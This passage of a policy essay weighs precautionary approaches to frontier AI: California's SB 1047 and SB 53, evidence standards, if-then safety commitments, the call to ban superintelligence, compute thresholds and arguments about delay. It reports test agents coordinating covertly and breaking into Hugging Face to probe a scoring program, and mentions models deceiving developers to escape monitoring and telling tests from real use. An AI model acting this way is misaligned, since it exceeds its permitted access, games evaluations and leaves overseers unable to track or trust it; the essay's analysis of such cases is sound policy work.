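| Before release | Assess the model, take reasonable care, and withhold it if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a summary of the risk assessment |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
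| Largest fine | 10 percent of the cost of training computation, 30 percent for repeat violations | $1 million |

SB 53 mainly requires a company to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The law does not prescribe how safe a model must be. According to the committee, legislators gave up several provisions to reduce opposition, including independent audits starting in 2030 and a maximum fine of $10 million. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) notes that the experts had warned against thresholds based on the developer, such as its number of employees, because they could miss important companies. A small company that trains a very large model only has to publish a basic report.

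SB 1047 counted certain kinds of events, such as the theft of a model, as incidents if they demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Under SB 53, theft and loss of control count only if somebody dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring still counts without any injury if this shows a materially higher risk. This change in what must be reported matters for precaution because near misses are the least harmful warnings a regulator can get, and a state that doesn't hear about most of them has a higher chance, q, of learning about a danger too late.

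### How much evidence to wait for

Both the expert group and the committee cited the first *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025), which 96 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It described an "evidence dilemma": early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared, especially if abilities improve in sudden leaps. The opening section uses numbers to work through the same choice between preparing now and waiting. The second edition (February 2026) kept the dilemma and also reported that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use. This makes test results less reliable at a time when policymakers are relying on them more.

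Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a high standard of evidence favours inaction. Tobacco and oil companies delayed regulation for decades by calling for more research. AI companies also control most of the evidence, since they decide who may examine their models and which results to publish. The three researchers proposed that governments begin with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to register and document large models and let outsiders audit them.

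The dangers of tobacco and oil were real. Casper and his colleagues don't list cases where companies asked for more research and the danger turned out to be imaginary, and such a list would support the opposite lesson. Their proposal still holds up fairly well, because registration and audits would also help to show that a danger was imaginary.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticized a different kind of evidence, estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They consider three ways to make such estimates. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with accidents, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. The second is to calculate the chance from a theory, as astronomers use physics to do for asteroid strikes, but no such theory exists for AI. The third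 is to rely on people's judgement, but a good forecasting record on ordinary questions does not show skill with rare events.

Forecasters often score themselves by squaring the gap between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 1 percent to each of a hundred disasters whose true probability is 1 in 10,000. If none of them happens, the hundred errors together add about 0.01 to the score. Giving 60 percent instead of 50 to one ordinary event that does not happen adds 0.11. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate the probability of rare disasters a hundredfold and still have an excellent record.

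The estimates also differ. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. The now-or-never rule in the worked example favours preparing when the probability is above 2 percent, so a planner would prepare if they used the experts' figure but not if they used the superforecasters'.

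Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should choose policies that are worth having whichever estimate is right, even the lowest. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they recommend resilience, or strengthening society's ability to withstand harm from any source. Their example is phishing, where criminals use fake emails to steal passwords. A language model can't detect whether the email it is writing is fraudulent, so they think the best defences are email filters and browsers, which also work against human fraudsters.

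They make a good case against basing policy on probabilities of extinction. That argument is weaker against SB 1047, because none of the bill's duties depended on such a probability. The bill addressed narrower harms, and testers can measure at least some of the abilities needed to cause them. Resilience works best when attacks start small and defenders can learn from them, as with phishing. It would help much less against a first attack with an engineered virus, unless hospitals and laboratories had already prepared for one.

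### The costs of precaution, and a possible legal duty

In *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin argued that regulating AI on the basis of speculative harms would lead to fewer useful products, slower adoption and less economic growth. They worked for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies. They preferred to let companies innovate by default and deal with problems as they appear.

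These losses belong in C, the cost of preparing, but supporters of regulation often leave them out. They can be very large for a restriction. For SB 53, they are mostly the cost of writing documents, which a company with more than $500 million in revenue can afford. Dealing with problems as they appear also assumes that q is low, so that the first problems are small enough to fix. Bommasani and colleagues add a possible loss from not preparing, since a serious safety failure could damage confidence in American AI products abroad.

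Three legal scholars contend that governments are not free to weigh the matter in this way. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI:

1. Scientists do not agree on how large the risk is, but they generally accept that it is not zero.
2. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, and it covers possible threats to humanity's existence.
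3. The human right to life requires states to protect people from threats to life, including uncertain ones.
4. So states must regulate AI to reduce the threat, without waiting for scientific proof.

The second step is the most disputed. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body declined to decide whether the precautionary principle was part of general international law. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only a trend toward making it part of that law. Druzin and colleagues themselves write that the principle's exact legal contours are still debated.

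In the first step, a risk that is merely "not zero" supports only what Hansson calls a mere possibility argument. Grey goo raised the same problem, since it was not impossible either. The UN committee that interprets the right to life limits the duty to reasonably foreseeable threats, which is close to Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be realistic. Scientists disagree about whether extinction by AI is reasonably foreseeable. Even if the duty exists, it doesn't determine whether a government should pass a bill like SB 1047 or one like SB 53.

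### Deciding in advance

A middle course is to decide now what to do if a particular ability appears. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, described this approach in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In one of his examples, if a model can guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure that users can't easily get it to do so. Nordmann had complained that writers on nanotechnology soon dropped their "if". A conditional rule keeps the "if", because nobody has to put the safeguards in place until a test suggests that the model has the ability.

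How well this works depends on how much evidence the rule requires. Suppose again that safeguards cost 1 and prevent a loss of 50, and that the next model has a 10 percent chance of having the dangerous ability. Under a strict rule, the developer adds safeguards only if tests prove that the model has the ability. Suppose the tests prove this 70 percent of the time when the ability exists, and never give a false alarm. The expected cost is then 0.1 × (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 50) = 1.57.

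Under a cautious rule, the developer adds safeguards unless tests rule the ability out. Suppose this rule misses 2 percent of dangerous models and puts unnecessary safeguards on 30 percent of harmless ones. The expected cost is 0.1 × (0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 50) + 0.9 × 0.3 × 1, or about 0.47. False alarms account for most of that, but the total is still less than a third of the strict rule's, and less than the cost of putting safeguards on every model, which is 1. The numbers are invented, but the cautious rule will usually have the lower expected cost when safeguards cost far less than a missed danger. If the safeguard were a halt to development, each false alarm would cost far more and the strict rule might be better.

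### Abilities that companies could not rule out

Anthropic's policy sets out AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. In early 2025, ASL-3 applied to any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use weapons that could cause mass casualties. Bommasani and colleagues report that in February 2025 Anthropic saw a "substantial probability" that its next model might need these safeguards.

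Three months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with these protections. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company said it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but could not rule this out, as it had been able to do for earlier models. In one experiment, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who used the model scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic added programs that check conversations and block help with such weapons, and made the model harder to steal.

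OpenAI followed in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can use a computer to carry out tasks. It had no definitive evidence that the system had reached its threshold for "High" biological capability, but applied the High safeguards as a precaution. Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches that threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe harm by creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI had written in April that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to do this.

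On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the higher "Critical" level for cyberattacks, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, this level included a model that could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it called Astra its first model at the Critical level, and two days later it began releasing it to selected customers. Only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

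In the Astra case, waiting for proof would have delayed the controls by more than three weeks. The two biology cases are harder to judge, because nobody has shown whether the models would have helped a novice make a weapon, and with the safeguards in place nobody may find out. The precautions were a light burden in all three cases, since each company still released its model. The companies might have decided differently if their rules had required them to keep a finished product off the market. They also chose the thresholds, ran most of the tests and interpreted the results themselves.

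### When companies rewrite their rules

A company can also change its rule before the rule becomes a burden. In February 2026, Anthropic adopted a new version of its policy that dropped its promise to pause development if it could not make a model adequately safe. Semafor reported the change in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and the newsletter Transformer called it *The end of voluntary pauses*. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Instead, it would publish plans for improving safety and regular reports on risk. This shift from preventing harm towards disclosure is similar to California's.

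Hansson's test of alternative causes provides a reasonable argument for the exception, since one company's pause achieves little if its rivals continue and somebody else may soon build the dangerous model anyway. But this was also true when Anthropic made the promise. A commitment that applies only to a company far ahead of its rivals offers no protection in a close race, when every company is under the most pressure to take risks.

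SB 53 covers part of this problem. A large developer must follow its published framework, and if it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain why. The law doesn't limit how much the developer can weaken the framework. SB 1047 would also have let a developer rewrite its safety protocol, but would still have banned it from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

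## The call to prohibit superintelligence, 2025 to 2026

California's two bills let developers go on building larger models as long as they took care or published their plans. About three weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on one kind of AI altogether. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch on 22 October. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is 30 words long. It asks for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would last until two conditions hold:

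1. There is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".
2. There is "strong public buy-in".

*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the first signatories. They were a varied group that included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, an adviser to the pope, and Prince Harry. Stuart Russell and Frank Wilczek, who in 2014 had compared AI with an alien message, also signed. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures.

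In a poll the institute released the same day, 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported the current lack of regulation. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The poll doesn't show that, because people can want regulation and still want their own country to develop superintelligence first.

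The Statement is a strong version of the precautionary principle, since development must stop until its proponents show that it is safe. It is stricter than the Wingspread Statement in one respect, because a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe would remain illegal without public support. In Manson's terms, the damage ranges from economic obsolescence to extinction and the remedy is a ban. The knowledge condition is very weak, because the preamble says only that many leading companies aim to build superintelligence in the coming decade and that this has raised concerns, without claiming that they can build it. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* expected the letter to feed the dispute among researchers over how likely superhuman AI is.

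Russell wrote that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. He is right that the prohibition could be lifted, but the condition is strict, because scientists would have to agree that a machine nobody has built *will* be safe. A later declaration, Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, requires consensus that people *can* build it safely, which is an easier standard to meet.

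### Pacing or prohibition

By the summer of 2026, the campaigners could cite a real incident. OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of about 1,200 agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own. Between 11 and 13 July, agents from the test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), found that the supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 agents joined the attack, and they seem to have mainly wanted to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

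Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI learned only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably done it, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). This is good evidence that a developer can lose track of its systems and find out late. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because these agents were far from it and people did stop them. Somebody who prefers to correct problems as they appear could also cite this incident.

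In September Dario Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed on its own to accepting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026). An open letter from employees of AI companies has a similar title, "Pacing the Frontier". Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a petition led by popular online video makers, also asks for a global slowdown through international agreements.

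Campaigners for a ban thought this was too little. Miotti argued in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction. That is true only if extra time would not help anyone learn to control such a system. The campaign for a ban has made some political progress. Miotti's nonprofit, ControlAI, has circulated a draft bill in Congress. On 8 September the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in the UK and require the government to seek an international ban. In the United States, Senator Sanders and Representative Casar announced legislation with the same aims.

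Axios's *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* reported that President Trump had rejected guardrails on AI by mid-September. The Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* quoted him as saying on 26 September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". Three days later he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026) describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable.

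His government has been more willing to plan. On 25 September it announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*. Neither step restricts what anyone may build. In *Statement: World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) of the Future of Life Institute welcomed calls for pacing and coordination but said the situation was urgent enough to require practical solutions.

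### Whether a ban costs nothing if superintelligence is impossible

Somebody who thinks superintelligence is impossible might seem to have no reason to oppose banning it, because a ban on something impossible, such as a perpetual-motion machine, would inconvenience nobody. Mowshowitz (2025) makes a similar argument about timing in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He notes that the Statement's loudest critics are confident that nobody will build superintelligence in the next few years. If they are right, he says, any reasonable version of the ban would barely affect AI development during those years.

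If a ban really had no downside when superintelligence is impossible, nobody would need to estimate p. Suppose superintelligence, if feasible, would cause a loss of 50, and a ban would prevent this loss but give up benefits worth 20. The total losses are then as follows.

| | Superintelligence is feasible | Superintelligence is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| No ban | 50 | 0 |
| A ban that affects nothing else | 20 | 0 |
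| A ban enforced through limits on computing | 20 | 10 |

The ban in the second row is better than no ban whenever p is above zero. The ban in the third row has an expected loss of 20p + 10(1 − p), compared with 50p without a ban. It is better only if p is above 0.25, so a planner still has to estimate feasibility.

Every detailed proposal resembles the third row, because inspectors can't recognise a superintelligence before it exists. They have to control something they can measure, usually the computation that developers use in training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them ban training a model with more than a set amount of computation, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

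Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose the lowest compute threshold in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Their agreement would forbid training above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring from 10²² upwards, while California's laws apply only from 10²⁶. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one with as much compute as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ operations) or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴), neither of which is a superintelligence.

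The draft treaty would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common AI chip, outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 running at half that speed would need about four years to reach the forbidden level. A university laboratory with a few more than 16 would have to accept inspectors, whatever it used the chips for.

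Limits on computing are not enough alone, because researchers keep finding ways to train models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²³ in five years, which is below the limit. They would also restrict research on better training methods, and check on the researchers through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. They want exemptions for uses such as self-driving cars, but they accept that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI and would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

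Society would bear nearly all of these burdens even if superintelligence were impossible, and the ban might never end. If superintelligence could not be built, scientists could hardly agree that it would be built safely, so the Statement's first condition for lifting the ban would never be met. The ban could then end only if a proof of impossibility persuaded governments, and existing attempts at such a proof have failed to persuade even most computer scientists.

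A higher limit would prohibit fewer training runs. Miotti and Aguirre have each proposed 10²⁷ operations, with licences required from 10²⁵. In *Chapter 8: How to not build AGI*, Aguirre (2025) proposes enforcing the rules partly through the chips themselves. A chip could report its location, connect only to approved chips, and stop working unless a regulator kept renewing its licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls such a system a "Compute Pause Button". But if training methods keep improving at the same rate, a model trained with 10²⁷ operations in two years' time will match one that would need about 10²⁸ today, so a limit fixed at 10²⁷ would protect less each year.

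Mowshowitz avoids most of the drawbacks of a ban by reading the Statement as forbidding only actions with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. Regulators could then wait until a project came close, but they would have to know when it was close. Scher and colleagues think nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire dangerous abilities, so they want a wide margin. The narrow ban therefore depends on q, the chance that warning comes too late, being low, and people who expect an intelligence explosion think q is high.

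### The charge of contradiction

Even an expensive ban could be worthwhile if it prevented extinction. Another objection is that the strong version of the precautionary principle can't recommend a ban, or anything else, because every option carries some risk of catastrophe. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Cass Sunstein called the principle paralysing for this reason. A country that forbids nuclear power may burn more coal, and a regulator that keeps a new drug off the market may leave patients to die of the disease. Sunstein thought people find the principle useful only because they notice some risks and overlook others. But he accepted a narrower rule for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as planners also count the cost of the precautions.

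The philosopher Steve Clarke applied the objection to future technologies the same year, naming AI research, nanotechnology and genetic engineering. He argued that any version of the principle strong enough to justify significant restrictions gives contradictory advice, and that versions without the contradiction are too weak to justify such restrictions.

In 2006 Martin Peterson, also a philosopher, proved a related result about the precautionary rule that, when two options could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, people should prefer the one less likely to do so. He showed that this rule is inconsistent with accepting trade-offs, which a reasonable decision maker should also do. If an option's ordinary outcomes get somewhat worse, some reduction in its chance of the fatal outcome should exactly make up for the loss. The original and changed options would then be equally good, but the rule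 still says that the safer one is better.

Peterson's precautionary rule would require a ban that ended all progress in AI, whatever that progress was worth, even if the ban only lowered the chance of extinction from 1 percent to 0.999 percent. His proof is a good reason to reject that rule, but most supporters of a ban don't need it to make their case. Scher and colleagues cite experts who put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10 percent, and argue that governments impose strict controls on risks hundreds of times less likely. Their argument is about the size of the risk and is compatible with trade-offs.

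### What delay could cost

Clarke's contradiction arises only if prohibiting the technology could also lead to catastrophe. For AI, one candidate is the loss of the benefits superintelligence might bring to people alive now. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, observes that about 170,000 people die every day and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition.

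In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. He supposes that medicine developed by a superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the superintelligence kills everybody at once, building it immediately raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds for any x below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If the new medicine added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and x would have to be below 33 percent.

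Bostrom then adds to his model the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. The average person has roughly a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year. If the risk from AI starts at 20 percent, a year's delay raises life expectancy only if it lowers that risk by about two percentage points. The best delay is longest when safety research makes steady but fairly slow progress. If progress is very fast, people soon have little left to gain by waiting, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little. Unless the initial risk is very high, the best delay is usually less than ten years. Bostrom favours reaching the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before full use, because researchers learn most about safety when they can study the actual system. The prohibition the Statement calls for would rule out this plan, since it covers development as well as use.

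In *full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the paper's position abhorrent under present circumstances. Part of the disagreement is about whose lives to count. Bostrom's calculation leaves out everyone not yet born, and in a note on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he warned that an overall verdict would have to consider other important factors. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom had argued that delaying advanced technology would forgo an enormous number of future lives, but that safety matters far more than speed if future people count equally. He estimated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

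The surgery comparison also leaves out consent, because a patient chooses the operation for herself, while a company that builds a superintelligence chooses for everybody. Bostrom acknowledges that the old and the sick have more reason to hurry than the young and healthy. The benefits he describes are at least as uncertain as the dangers, since they require that superintelligence is feasible, that somebody controls it, and that it can defeat ageing. A sceptic who dismisses extinction by AI as speculation should dismiss a life expectancy of 1,400 years for the same reason.

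Delaying superintelligence could also make the world more dangerous. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that delay gives people more time to make AI safe but leaves them exposed for longer to other threats, such as engineered diseases, that a superintelligence might help prevent. He concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk if the risk from AI is large compared with all other risks combined, and tends to increase it otherwise.

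### A rival state getting there first

The other common objection to a ban is that somebody else will ignore it. Scher and colleagues largely agree when the ban is only national. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcing the ban elsewhere, the next developer might need a couple of years. They therefore want the two countries to lead a coalition that tracks chips worldwide, starts with export controls and sanctions against states that refuse, and goes further if necessary.

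Such a coalition would have to detect cheating, and Bostrom lists several ways it could fail. Research might move to less careful countries or into secret military projects, and accusations of cheating might start a conflict. If the ban stopped only training while chips and methods kept improving, progress could be dangerously sudden once the ban ended. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders might have to choose between the risk that a secret project succeeds and the risk of abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

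Fear of a rival can be mistaken, as the Allies' fear of a German atomic bomb was by 1942, and it can speed up the technology people fear. Knowing where the other side's chips are would give each side better evidence than the Allies had about Germany. Governments could start sharing chip locations without agreeing to ban anything.

### Steel's reply

Daniel Steel answered the charge of contradiction in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He thinks the contradiction appears only when people leave the principle vague. Anyone who uses it must first say what damage counts and how much evidence is enough, then apply the same standard to the precaution. Manson's chain of events from emissions cuts to nuclear war, for example, fails any standard that requires a scientifically plausible mechanism. If the standard would also rule out the precaution, the argument for the precaution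 fails. If several precautions pass, people should choose the least costly.

The case for banning superintelligence is weaker if supporters rely on all the harms listed in the Statement's preamble, which include the loss of freedom and civil liberties. Enforcing a ban by inspecting data centres and having intelligence agencies watch researchers would threaten these too, and how surveillance does so is much better understood than how superintelligence would. Scher and colleagues reply that a superintelligence controlled by a few people would threaten freedom far more. That may be true, but the ban would certainly bring surveillance, while the superintelligence it guards against might be impossible.

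Supporters can avoid this by counting only extinction. That excludes disease and recession, which don't threaten to kill everyone, and most of Bostrom's case for speed. A ban could still lead to extinction in two ways. A national ban might push development towards a less careful country, and a global ban might start a war if its members enforced it by attacking a data centre in a nuclear-armed state. Many scientists doubt that even a large nuclear war would kill everyone, so a global ban might narrowly pass. But it is also the most expensive kind, and Steel's second requirement would favour a cheaper measure that gave the same protection, though supporters say there is none.

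The result of Hansson's test of alternative effects is similarly conditional. As with grey goo, the benefit most likely to defeat the case for a ban is protection against some other threat to everyone's survival. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord guessed that AI has about a 1 in 10 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century, and engineered diseases about 1 in 30. On those figures, a superintelligence certain to prevent every such disease would offset only a third of the danger it brought, which is not enough to defeat the case for a ban. It would be enough if the chance for AI were 1 in 100. Critics can also argue that nobody knows which outcome is more plausible, and under Hansson's rule that is enough to cancel the case for a ban.

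### Preparing for it instead

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) assume that superintelligence may well arrive and ask what people must do beforehand. They think AI that can replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. To illustrate this pace, they imagine the events after 1925 happening ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project would take three months, and President Kennedy would have about 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum over Cuba.

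If people can control a superintelligence, it could solve many of the resulting problems for them. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore recommend early work mainly where later help would come too late:

- *The problem arrives first.* A small group might use fairly advanced AI to seize a government before anyone has a superintelligence to help prevent it.
- *The work takes years.* Countries need time to negotiate treaties, and officials need time to learn a subject.
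- *Early rules will last.* Countries may agree new rules for outer space by about 2027, and the last major treaty has stood for nearly 60 years.
- *Agreement depends on not knowing who will win.* The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of future resources to a 20 percent chance of controlling everything. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to share.

This argument about lead time also implies that some work can wait. For example, they see limited value in preparing for advanced nanotechnology now because they expect it to come late, though they would like a few people to study it.

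They say that much of this preparation wastes little if no intelligence explosion happens, and they compare it to home insurance, which nobody can buy once the house is on fire. The claim is convincing for several of their proposals. Officials who learn to use AI will benefit from it anyway, and an agreed trigger, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers, takes almost no effort to define. The claim is less convincing for spreading data centres across several democratic countries, or for giving legal rights to digital minds that may never exist. They also suggest mandatory tests that would slow the fastest period of progress, a much milder restriction than a ban.

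Some of their advice conflicts with the Statement. They suggest that starting the intelligence explosion earlier could make it less abrupt, because progress in training methods now would leave less room for a sudden jump later. Scher and colleagues would forbid research into those methods. If superintelligence is feasible and nobody can control it, bringing it forward could be disastrous. A planner who is unsure could leave out this advice and keep the rest.

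A planner could also prepare for a ban without imposing one. Scher and colleagues accept that governments will not agree to their treaty now, and propose starting with transparency and trust-building measures. They want the treaty text ready in case leaders change their minds. Drafting it costs a few salaries, and finding out where the chips are would help a ban work sooner if governments decided they needed one.
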